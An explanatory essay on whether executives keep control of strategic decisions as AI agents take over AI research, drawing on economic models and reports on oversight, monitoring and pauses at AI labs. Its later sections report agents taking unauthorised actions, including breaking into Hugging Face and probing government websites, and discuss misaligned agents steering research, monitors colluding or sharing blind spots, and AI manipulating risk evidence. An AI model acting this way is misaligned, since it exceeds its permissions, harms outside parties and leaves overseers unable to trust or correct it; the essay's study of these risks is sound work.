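# Whether human executives are losing control of decisions in AI-driven corporate and industrial research

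## What it means to control a research decision

Industrial research is research that a company pays for in the hope of a product, a process or a patent. By custom, executives choose which fields the company works in, how much money and equipment each project gets, when to give up on a project and when a result is ready to leave the laboratory. Executives here means the chief executive, the head of research, and the boards and committees around them. Scientists and engineers choose how to do the work.

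AI systems now write research code, run experiments, suggest what to study next and advise managers. Many of them are AI agents, which use tools to take many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. The shift is easiest to see in AI development. For most of the field's history, people drove every step of that work, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now delegates a growing share of it to AI systems.

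Strategic decisions are choices about which research to fund, pursue, scale up, stop or release, as opposed to how to carry out a given task. An executive can delegate a great deal of work and still control all of these decisions, but they can also sign off on every one and control very few. To tell these situations apart, we need a clear idea of what control means, and economists worked out much of this well before AI agents existed.

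### The decisions inside one project

Take an invented example. An AI company wants its models to work reliably on tasks that would take a person several days, and some of its researchers think that a new training recipe would help. Companies differ in how they divide up the choices that follow, but a common arrangement looks something like this:

| Decision | What it might be in this project | Who normally makes it |
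|---|---|---|
| Field | Work on long tasks rather than on cheaper models | Executives |
| Funding | Twelve researchers and a fixed share of the company's computing power for six months | Executives |
| Research question | Find out whether models fail at long tasks because they lose track of the goal or because they plan badly | Research lead |
| Experiment | Train three small models on different mixtures of data | Researchers |
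| Next experiment | Repeat a surprising result, drop one mixture or try a fourth | Researchers |
| Scaling up | Spend a large training run on the best recipe | Executives, on the team's advice |
| Adoption | Build the recipe into the company's main model | Head of research |
| Release | Offer the new model to customers | Executives and a safety committee |

The right-hand column fits what economists have observed in other kinds of firm. Aghion and Tirole (1997) write in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that headquarters have traditionally kept control of long-term investments and of anything that affects the rest of the company, and have often left manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment to the divisions. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) read the public record as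 showing that chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees at AI companies still hold the consequential go/no-go decisions, made at a fixed point, on whether something goes ahead.

Executives therefore make few of the decisions in a project, mostly at the beginning and the end, but the decisions made in between affect theirs. By the time the proposal for a large training run reaches the head of research, the team has made perhaps a hundred small choices about what to test, what to compare it with and which odd results to ignore. Those choices determine which recipe the team proposes. Someone with no say over the large run can still greatly influence it by choosing the experiments that lead up to it.

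The hours that people spend on each kind of work also reveal little about who is in control. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, interviewed AI researchers in 2024 and found that forming hypotheses and planning research were vital but seemed to take relatively little of a project's time. An AI system could therefore do most of the work in the example while people still chose the question, or it could take over that choice with little effect on the hours people worked.

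### Four steps in a single decision

Each row of the table is itself made up of several acts. Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen, two financial economists, separated them in "Separation of Ownership and Control" (1983). They distinguished four steps:

- Initiation: someone generates a proposal for using the organisation's resources.
- Ratification: someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
- Implementation: someone carries out the approved proposal.
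- Monitoring: someone measures how the people responsible performed, and rewards them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen asked why large companies survive even though their managers spend other people's money. Part of their answer was that these companies have some people initiate and implement decisions ("decision management") and others ratify and monitor them ("decision control"). A manager who wants to spend shareholders' money on a pet project therefore needs someone else's approval.

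In the example, the research team proposes the large training run, the head of research approves it, engineers carry it out, and a review some weeks later compares the result with the forecast. An AI agent could take over any one of these steps without the others. If it writes the training code and watches the machines overnight, implementation has moved to the AI, but the head of research has lost nothing. If people write all the code but an AI agent reads the results of the small experiments and drafts the case for the large run, initiation has moved. An automated audit of forecasts against outcomes would shift monitoring in the same way. Even ratification can move easily, for instance if the company lets any run below a certain cost start as soon as an AI reviewer clears it.

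The steps depend on one another, though. A head of research who only ratifies proposals relies on the proposer for her options and on the monitor for reports of how the last project went. If AI systems do the proposing, implementing and monitoring, she still formally makes the decision, but everything she knows about it comes from the systems whose proposals she is judging. Fama and Jensen's reasoning gives a company some grounds to avoid this. They favoured separate decision control where managers do not bear the financial consequences of their decisions, and an AI agent bears even less of those consequences than a salaried manager does. They were writing about people, so this extends their argument, though the extension seems fairly natural.

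### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole offer a theory of what happens when someone has the right to decide but little information. They call the right to decide *formal authority*. It can come from ownership, a contract, a corporate charter, custom or the law, which also limits how much of it a company's board may give away. *Real authority* is effective control over what is decided, and in their account it depends on who knows what. For example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects, meaning that they approve them without forming an independent judgement.

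They then build a small mathematical model of a principal (the boss) and an agent who works for her. The agent is a person, so this section uses "subordinate" to avoid confusion with AI agents. The two can carry out one project or none. There are at least three candidate projects, which all look alike at the start. Each would bring the principal some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, such as new skills, a better career or an easier job. For each person, at least one candidate is so bad that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing.

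Both then study the candidate projects. The principal has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate has probability *e* of doing the same. Either can raise their own probability by putting in more effort, but effort is burdensome.

If the principal holds formal authority, three things can happen. With probability *E* she is informed, and she picks the project that is best for her, whatever the subordinate thinks. If she is uninformed and he is informed, he proposes the project that is best for him and she accepts it. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability

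(1 − *E*) × *e*

If the principal is informed 60% of the time (*E* = 0.6) and the subordinate 50% of the time (*e* = 0.5), the subordinate's choice prevails with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If the principal then becomes very busy (*E* = 0.1) and the subordinate very well informed (*e* = 0.9), his choice prevails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. No contract, job title or approval form has changed, and the principal can still overrule him, but she now seldom knows enough to see a reason to do so.

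If she gave up the formal right as well, the subordinate would get his way whenever he was informed, which happens with probability *e*. His chance of getting his way would rise from 0.20 to 0.50 at the first pair of values, but only from 0.81 to 0.90 at the second. (This holds *E* and *e* fixed, whereas in the full model they shift when authority does.) The gap is *E* × *e*, the probability that both sides are informed, because only then can they knowingly disagree. So the less likely an executive is to be informed, the less it matters whether she keeps the right to decide. Even if a company truthfully announced that people approve every major research decision, we would learn little about who controls those decisions unless we also knew something about *E*.

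### When accepting the proposal makes sense

The result assumes that an uninformed principal does better by accepting the proposal than by refusing it. Aghion and Tirole build this in through congruence, α, which measures how well the two parties' interests match. If the subordinate's favourite project goes ahead, the principal can expect a fraction α of the profit that her own favourite would have brought. The model takes α to be above zero and at most one. Rubber-stamping is therefore rational for an uninformed principal, because she expects some profit if she accepts and gets none if she refuses.

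Losing real authority need not leave the principal worse off, either. Write *B* for the profit from her favourite project. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*

If interests match completely (α = 1), moving from the first pair of numbers to the second raises her expected profit from 0.80*B* to 0.91*B*, even though she has far less control. If the subordinate's favourite is worth only half as much to her as her own (α = 0.5), the same move lowers her expected profit from 0.70*B* to about 0.51*B*. The two pairs give her the same expected profit when α is roughly 0.82. How much an executive should mind losing control to a well-informed AI system therefore depends heavily on how closely the system's proposals match what the company wants, which is much harder to observe than the number of proposals she has approved.

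If interests diverged so far that the subordinate's favourite project would on average lose the principal money, an uninformed principal who knew this would refuse it. Her formal authority would protect her even though she could not tell a good project from a bad one. This case lies outside the basic model, but Aghion and Tirole discuss a related one in a footnote. There, one of the relevant projects would harm the principal, and the subordinate can prove what each project is worth. She can then make her approval conditional on evidence that rules out the harmful project, so her formal authority has some effect even when she is uninformed.

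That remedy needs what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the other party can check immediately and at no cost. Soft information cannot be checked and amounts to a suggestion. Research produces both kinds. If an AI agent reports that a recipe improved a test score, someone can rerun the test, although not for free. But when the agent reports that one line of research looks more promising than another, there may be no result to check for a year. The choice of a field or research question tends to rest on soft information, which suggests that strategic decisions are among the hardest for an approver to protect with this remedy.

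The principal may also not know α, which is a harder problem. Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI companies cannot currently guarantee that their agents pursue the goals the developers intend, and that testing whether they do is getting harder. An executive who does not know α cannot work out whether it is sensible to accept proposals on trust. A run of good results on small matters helps a little, but the agent's proposals could still serve the company badly on large ones.

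### What pushes the principal's knowledge down

*E* and *e* also affect each other. In the model, the principal's gain from becoming slightly better informed is proportional to 1 − α*e*. With α at 0.8, this is 0.6 when the subordinate is informed half the time and 0.28 when he is informed 90% of the time. A reliable, well-informed subordinate thus removes more than half of her reason to study the projects herself, even if nobody deceives or excludes her. If the same holds for AI systems, we should expect executives to look less closely at proposals as the systems improve, and to have reasonable grounds for doing so each time.

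Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority. A principal who oversees too many activities has little time for each. Urgent decisions leave no time for a thorough review. Directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives, for example, usually have to approve it. When a subordinate has several superiors, each has less reason to intervene. A superior may also build a reputation for leaving minor matters alone, which encourages subordinates to take initiative. Overload and urgency seem the most relevant to AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that automated researchers can work faster than people and produce more experiments, code and decisions for someone to review.

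One part of Aghion and Tirole's theory may apply less well to AI systems. In their model, a subordinate works harder when he expects to get his way, so a principal who studies every project closely discourages him from finding good ones. Much of their paper is about this trade-off, which gives the principal a reason to hold back. A company can make an AI system better informed by giving it more computing power or wider access to data, and a manager's scrutiny need not discourage the system. An executive could in principle have a high *E* while the system has a high *e*. The obstacle would be the attention this requires of her, plus any delay her scrutiny adds.

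Some arrangements fall between full approval and full delegation. Under what Aghion and Tirole call *contingent delegation*, the subordinate starts projects without asking, and the principal can stop them later, though the interruption causes some loss. She steps in only when she gains more from stopping the project than she loses by interrupting it. Experiments that AI agents may launch on their own and people may cancel work this way. Executives keep real power over these experiments, but it works only on mistakes that are serious enough to justify an interruption and that someone notices in time.

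### How much of the work AI does

Public claims about AI in research usually describe how much of the work AI does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides a common scale for this. O\*NET is the database economists use to break American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI similarly divided the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. Anthropic uses the same scale but labels the levels AL0 to AL5 (AL stands for automation level).

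| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | All of the task |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional help with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | The task, in the same way as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task to a meaningful degree | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task under close human direction | Make the calls and stitch the pieces together |
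| AL4, leads | Most of the task, end to end, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| AL5, autonomous | The task end to end | Little or nothing |

The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for decisions. In the training recipe example, a researcher at AL3 might ask an AI agent for a data-processing script, look at it, ask for a training script, choose the settings herself and then put the pieces together. At AL4 she might ask whether the recipe still helps when the model is ten times larger. The agent would run the experiments, with some correction from her along the way, and write an analysis. She would then accept the result or send it back. Pistillo and colleagues infer that people at AL4 plausibly no longer make the granular decisions on the way to a goal. They still choose the goal, at least in this example, and approve the results.

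"AI leads" is thus a more modest claim than it sounds. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, but under the definition used, a person still supervises and approves. At AL5, in Mint's account of Anthropic's usage, a system would itself identify a problem, decide how to address it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

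The scale also has limits as a measure of control. Epoch AI describes its own ratings as quite subjective. Each rating also covers a single task, and some tasks matter more to control than others. Epoch AI's list includes writing code, deciding which experiment to run next, and deciding whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project. AL4 for writing code changes almost nothing about who makes the decisions in the table above, but AL4 for choosing the next experiment means that an AI system makes most of that choice and a person approves it. An average over all the tasks can hide this difference. It can also hide a single line of research in which AI leads every task, as Pistillo and colleagues warn, if people remain somewhat involved in most other lines of research.

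### Execution, review, direction-setting and authorisation

For this reason, Pistillo and colleagues sort research work by function as well as by level. *Execution* is doing the work, such as writing code or generating training data. *Review* is watching AI agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their goals, plans and results. They divide decision-making into two functions. *Direction-setting* is deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. *Authorisation* is approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong, such as a costly training run, a model release or looser oversight of AI agents.

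These functions match Fama and Jensen's steps fairly well. Execution is implementation, review is close to monitoring, and authorisation is ratification when the stakes are high. Direction-setting is harder to match. It begins as initiation, but a cheap experiment may have no separate approval step, in which case whoever proposes the experiment also decides on it.

Review and authorisation both depend on the approver's knowledge, which is *E* in Aghion and Tirole's model. Chan and colleagues define oversight as requiring someone to both understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. They distinguish the capacity for oversight from actual oversight, since a company may have the right experts and still skip the check because of cost or negligence. An executive who can veto a proposal but does not understand the experiments behind it would meet only part of their definition.

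The boundary between direction-setting and authorisation depends on where a company sets its threshold for approval. In the training example, the head of research might have to approve any run above a certain cost. AI agents could then use as much computing power on a thousand small experiments as one large run would need, and pursue a research direction of their own without asking for her approval. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose tracking the computing power that agents may allocate at their own discretion, as well as the automation level of each task.

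## The case that executives are losing control

People who think executives are losing control mostly accept that executives still approve the big steps today, but they expect this to change for ordinary commercial reasons. Pistillo and colleagues make the fullest version of the case. They describe a process called "Handoff", in which an AI company delegates all its research and development functions to AI agents that run inside the company. They define Handoff as complete once agents develop their own successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation.

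Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) used the term more loosely, to mean people handing over "significant decision-making power" to AI systems. This definition suits the question about executives better, because executives could lose control of most strategic decisions while many people still worked in the process.

### From execution to review to decisions

In this account, people hand over execution first. Agents already write most of the research code and help produce the data and feedback that companies use to train new models. They produce far more work than people can check, so companies use other AI systems to review it. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) as potentially harmful each week, and that people review about 50 of them. They estimate that this amounts to 0.0001% of agent activity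 or less, counting only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. These figures cover safety monitoring and leave out researchers who read their own agents' results before using them, so people may check much more of the work than the percentage suggests.

Pistillo and colleagues expect human oversight to weaken before anyone formally gives it up. Reviewers mostly see what AI monitors pass on to them. As the volume grows, they can either approve the work without checking it or hand its review to more agents. Once agents propose research priorities as well as carry them out, people may lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing and why. An executive might then approve a large training run based on experiments that AI agents chose, ran and checked. In Aghion and Tirole's model, her probability of being informed, *E*, would have fallen at every stage while her formal authority stayed the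 same.

The evidence for this last stage is thinner. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues claim that companies increasingly leave important choices to AI agents, including whether a model is safe and whether to deploy it. But in their section on decision-making, they describe this as the least advanced part of Handoff and say that people still set the higher-level direction and make the go/no-go decisions. They infer the stronger claim from the growing share of work that Claude leads, but people still approve the output at that level of automation. A better example is an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment, though people still set the direction, which was their only meaningful role. For strategic decisions, then, the Apollo argument is mainly a forecast.

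If the forecast is right, it matters a great deal, because some of the agents might be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. A misaligned agent that set research directions could favour model designs that are hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste resources. It could also influence how the company trains and tests the next model, which might then be misaligned too. Pistillo and colleagues see a significant chance that an AI company will eventually hand control of its research to such an agent without knowing it.

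### The bottleneck

A company that values control would let this happen mainly for the sake of speed. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. The rest takes as long as before, which limits how much faster the whole job can get. Pistillo and colleagues apply this reasoning to research and treat people as the part that does not speed up.

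Suppose that people account for a fraction *h* of a project's time and that AI makes everything else *k* times faster. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

The table shows what happens if people start with 20% of the time, and what happens if AI then takes over half of their work at the same speed as the rest.

| Speed of the automated part | Whole project if people keep their 20% | Share of the new, shorter project that people take up | Whole project if AI takes over half of the human work |
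|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 3.6 times faster | 71% | 5.3 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 4.8 times faster | 96% | 9.2 times faster |
| No limit | 5 times faster | 100% | 10 times faster |

If the human step takes a fifth of a project's original time, the project can never run more than five times faster while that step stays, however good the AI gets. Raising the speedup of the automated part from 10 times to 100 times makes the whole project only about a third faster. Handing half of the human work to the AI would then nearly double the project's speed, whereas it would have added less than 50% when the automated part was 10 times faster. As the AI improves, the company therefore gives up more speed by keeping people in the process, even though their job hasn't changed.

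A company without rivals might accept this, but Pistillo and colleagues think competition makes it much harder, because AI companies expect an early advantage to grow once their models help build the next ones. Anthropic has written that such an advantage could become "a durable lead in AI itself". An executive who wants to keep a review step must then weigh it against the risk of falling behind permanently. She and her rivals might all prefer to keep the step but drop it because none trusts the others to keep it.

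### What the 80% waiting figure measures

Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), seems to show the bottleneck in practice. It concludes that human attention now limits what the company's agents produce, and finds that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast Claude would make such a session only 1.25 times faster, while instant human replies would make it five times faster.

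However, the 80% figure covers less than it first appears to. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, it refers to interactive sessions, in which an employee and Claude work back and forth. It presumably leaves out autonomous agents, since the study counts their hours separately, as a passage in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* shows. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, the figure is also a share of the elapsed time in sessions, which differs from the time a project takes. Someone who runs five sessions side by side and attends to each in turn will leave most of them waiting at any moment, even if she never stops working and the project is on schedule. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether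 keeping agents busy matters to the business.

The agents may also be waiting for instructions, decisions, feedback or approvals, according to Business Today. One engineer in the study complained that agents present trivial requests as urgently as real emergencies. Probably very little of the waiting is for an executive. The 80% figure is good evidence that employees' attention is scarce, but it is almost no evidence about who makes strategic decisions.

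Another estimate from the study has more bearing on control. It concerns how long an employee would need to read everything that their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department:

- Marketing and communications: 12 hours
- Legal, policy and trust: 26 hours
- Finance and accounting: 43 hours
- Engineering and research: 424 hours, in a week that has 168

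Much of this text is probably not worth reading, and no manager reads everything her staff write either, so someone has to select what people see. Employees have begun to give that job to AI as well. Hochstein mentions an agent that sorts through other agents' requests. Selection is most needed in research, where agents work 19 hours for every employee hour, compared with about six across the company, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. If AI systems select what people see at every level up to the head of research, they influence what she knows before she considers any proposal.

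### Losing influence without a takeover

Pistillo and colleagues worry most about agents with the wrong goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over whole societies even if no AI system plots against them. Economies and states have served people tolerably well, they argue, partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that depends on its citizens' labour has a reason to care about what they want. If AI systems do the same work more cheaply, that dependence weakens, and people lose some of their influence. This can happen without anyone seizing power, because each replacement can make sense to whoever decides on it, and those who hold back lose out to competitors.

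Something similar could happen inside a company, although this extends the original argument. A head of research depends on her staff for more than their labour. Some tell her when a result looks wrong or explain why a project has stalled, and they could continue the research if she switched off the AI agents. If agents replace most of these people, she keeps the right to stop the agents, but it would be too damaging to use because it might halt the company's research altogether.

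But staff also limit what executives can do by objecting, delaying and resigning. An executive with thousands of obedient agents might control research more tightly than any predecessor. Replacing staff with AI could therefore strengthen or weaken her control, depending on whether the agents do what she wants and whether she can tell if they don't.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and colleagues (2026), also warns about the loss of expertise. The paper considers AI-driven acceleration that would compress years of AI progress into months or less. People learn to judge research largely by doing it, so a company that automates the work may also stop producing people who can judge it. There is a hint of this in Anthropic's hiring, where junior employees fell from 27% of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026, according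 to TechRadar. Hochstein points out that senior engineers start as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. Anthropic's engineers have also worried about their own skills, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025), which describes a company study that surveyed 132 of them.

None of this measures whether anyone's judgement has got worse, and Anthropic can still hire experienced people trained at other companies. But lost expertise would be harder to reverse than a shortage of attention. An overloaded executive can set aside a week to study one important proposal, but the week will not help much if neither she nor anyone around her can tell a good experiment from a bad one.

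### Whether companies give up what is costly to keep

The bottleneck argument shows that human decisions can become expensive, but not that companies will give them up. Companies keep many slow and costly checks, such as audits and second signatures, because the law requires them or because mistakes would cost more.

Suppose that each day of delay costs an AI company $5 million, that a human review of a release takes two days, and that a disastrous release would do $2 billion of harm, all of it borne by the company. The review costs $10 million in delay, so it is worth keeping if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point. Tougher competition raises the cost of delay, and better AI reviewers reduce what the human review adds, so both weaken the company's reason to keep it. Pistillo and colleagues note that the public may bear much of the harm from a failure. If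 the company would bear only $500 million of the $2 billion, the review must lower the chance of disaster by more than two percentage points before the company gains from keeping it. The company could then drop a review that is well worth its cost once harm to the public is counted.

Amdahl's law is also less of a threat to strategic decisions than to everyday approvals, because strategic decisions take up so little of a project. Suppose executives spend two days of a 100-day project deciding whether to scale up. Removing those two days saves 2% of the time. If AI makes the other 98 days of work ten times faster, the decision takes up 17% of the project, which may be tolerable. The decision takes up half of the project only if the rest becomes about fifty times faster, and limited computing power may keep research from ever getting that fast. If a training run occupies the machines for weeks,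 executives can think about the next one during the run without delaying anything.

We should therefore expect companies to remove people from small, frequent choices first and from large, rare ones last, if at all. This only partly protects executives' control, because they could still spend their two days of deliberation on a shortlist that AI agents had drawn up.

Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions with its agents, including its coding agent Claude Code, provides some evidence of what people do when close supervision becomes a burden. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of work steps compared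 with 5% for new users. They seem to have kept control by intervening afterwards instead of approving in advance, which is close to Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation. However, the two groups may differ in ways other than experience, and the data cover coding tasks rather than the direction of research.

The weakness of intervening afterwards is delay. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an AI monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run still continued for another two and a half hours, during which an agent can do a lot.

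Companies can also choose to accept slower progress. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their AI work in 2026 over safety concerns. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, although Pistillo and colleagues note that it has not specified which decisions.

### When human judgement is the scarce input

The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb offer a more basic reply in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). The title refers to the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, a product's quality is calculated by multiplying together the quality of every task that goes into it, so one badly done task spoils the rest. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over some of her tasks, she can concentrate on the others and do them better.

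A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters. A researcher splits her time equally between running experiments and judging which results to pursue, and the quality of each task equals the share of her time it gets. The project's quality is the product of the two, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An AI system then takes over the experiments and does them at a quality of 0.6. She can now spend all her time on judgement, so the project's quality rises to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

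Now consider handing over the judgement as well. Before any automation, an AI system that took over only the judgement would have improved the project if its quality was above 0.25, because she could then have given all her time to the experiments. Once AI runs the experiments, an AI judge has to beat a person who does nothing else, which means a quality above 1. Automating the work has made it four times harder to justify automating the decision. (This ignores her salary and any gain in speed.)

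The person is the bottleneck in both Amdahl's law and this model, but the two have opposite implications because Amdahl's law measures time and Gans and Goldfarb's model measures quality. Time probably matters more for minor choices that are easy to undo. Quality seems to matter more for most strategic decisions, which take days to make and can waste months of work if they are wrong.

Some of Anthropic's evidence fits the reply. Wilmers and colleagues found that the company's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement rather than technical expertise. Anthropic also studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the execution decisions. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Anthropic economist Peter McCrory argued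 that human oversight is worth more on complex tasks because Claude struggles most with them. But he said this in January, and the models have improved considerably since.

The reply fails once an AI system makes the decision better than a person who gives it her full attention. Keeping her would then make decisions worse as well as slower. The reply could also fail much sooner, because it depends on automation leaving her free to concentrate. If agents bring the researcher ten projects to judge instead of one, each gets a tenth of her time, and the quality of her judgement falls from 1 to 0.1. An AI judge with a quality of only 0.2 would then do better, though it is far worse than she would be with a single project. Judging by the 424 hours of weekly reading, this seems to be a real danger in research.

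A higher value for human judgement does not guarantee human control either. A company might pay a few senior people very well for their judgement even though everything they know about a project comes from AI summaries. To form their own view, they would need time to look at some of the experiments themselves. Executives could create that time by having agents start fewer projects, but they would lose some of the speed they adopted the agents for.

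## The case that executives still decide, and may decide more

People who doubt that executives are losing control to AI make several independent points. Some say that executives never had the kind of control they now seem to be losing. Others note that people still make the largest decisions, and that in 2026 they repeatedly used this power to stop AI work. Still others worry about the opposite problem, in which a few executives gain power because they need fewer employees.

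### Compared with human researchers

The chief executive of a car company can approve a new engine even if she can't check the combustion calculations. She relies on engineers, who chose which designs to test and which results to show her. In 1997, long before AI agents wrote proposals, Aghion and Tirole described executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. So if an executive approves an agent's proposal without fully understanding it, we can't conclude that she lost control to the agent, because she may have had no more control when people wrote the proposals.

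Any loss of control to AI agents should be measured against the control executives had with human teams, not against complete control. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a team's choice prevails when the team is informed about a proposal and the executive is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head of research is informed about 30% of proposals and her human team about 80%. The team's choice then prevails with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If AI agents replace the team and are informed about 90% of proposals, their choice prevails with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, only 0.07 more than the team's. If the agents also help her understand more of the proposals, so that she is informed about 40%, the probability falls to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and she has slightly more control than she had with the human team.

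AI may make it easier for a manager to check the work she oversees. Chan and colleagues, in their work on measuring automation, note that AI systems produce extensive logs and written reasoning, which can make their work easier to audit than the same work done by people. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical with employees and which few employees would accept. If agents take over routine tasks, researchers have more time for checking, though they may spend it on making models more capable instead. A manager can also ask an agent to repeat an analysis with no memory of its first answer, which she can't do with a person.

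But the comparison leaves out some of what makes human specialists manageable. They disagree with one another, so if one team oversells its training recipe, another team that wants the same computing power has a reason to point out the flaws, and the head of research learns about them without studying the recipe herself. Agents built on the same model may all miss the same flaw. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, or collude with them. An executive may also have worked with her chief scientist for ten years, whereas companies replace their models every few months, and one model's good record is limited evidence about the next.

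The comparison is a good reason not to treat an uninformed approval as proof that AI has taken over. The comparison is less reassuring about the future, because companies have had a long time to build rival teams, careers and reputations around human specialists and have only just started to build equivalents for agents.

### Who has the final say

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about AI in its own research, that people still choose what the research should focus on and which ideas and results to follow up, and that they have the final word on scaling up, pausing and deploying systems. This covers nearly every strategic decision. However, "people" includes researchers as well as executives, and the claim is the company's description of itself.

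The companies' written rules are more specific about who approves what. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, took effect in July 2026. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months on whether the benefits of the company's models justify their dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who approves the safeguards for the company's most capable models.

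| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk and advise | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company |
| Decide | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, which can approve or reject the advice |
| Oversee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

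Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. The two executives normally make the decision and then share it with the board and the trust. But the board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other companies' models create anyway. Executives therefore have less freedom when they justify a decision by what rivals are doing.

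OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework. The approval chain in the table was probably still in force during the events described below, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* described the two documents together as the company's practices that May.

Both companies' rules leave the final decision about danger to people, but they do not settle who chooses the research. AI agents could pick every research question at Anthropic without breaching the approval procedure, as long as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer accepted the risks. The policy limits this by requiring a Risk Report to cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The same two people would therefore review delegation on that scale, although the report might come after deployment.

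Anthropic's policy also warns that once AI systems can automate the work of large research teams, they may do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and may also be good at deceiving people and obscuring evidence. It recommends that developers then consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. The chief executive would still sign the report, but the signature would give little assurance that the report was sound if the company had skipped that check.

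### The stops of 2026

Executives' actions are better evidence of their control than rules are, particularly when the company has a lot to lose from those actions. We can't tell from approvals alone whether executives are in control, but if they stop work that the company badly wants to continue, they have at least used their authority.

In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their agents had taken actions nobody had authorised, including breaking into other organisations' systems. The discovery with the largest effect at OpenAI was that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended, and that same day shut down the service that runs code during training. It later restored the service with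 more restrictions.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a longer stop that followed. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested new safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the large run to 28 August, more than five weeks after the shutdown.

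OpenAI made another decision in August more quickly and based it on different information. Over a few days, internal tests showed large gains in hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from these tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of capability, the level at which it requires safeguards during development as well as before release. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and it restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments.

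OpenAI's September pause came after the incident mentioned earlier, in which a flagged run continued for another two and a half hours. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September and reported that, by 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On this account, OpenAI took at most five days to decide on the wider pause. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer, which would mean the decision took much longer.

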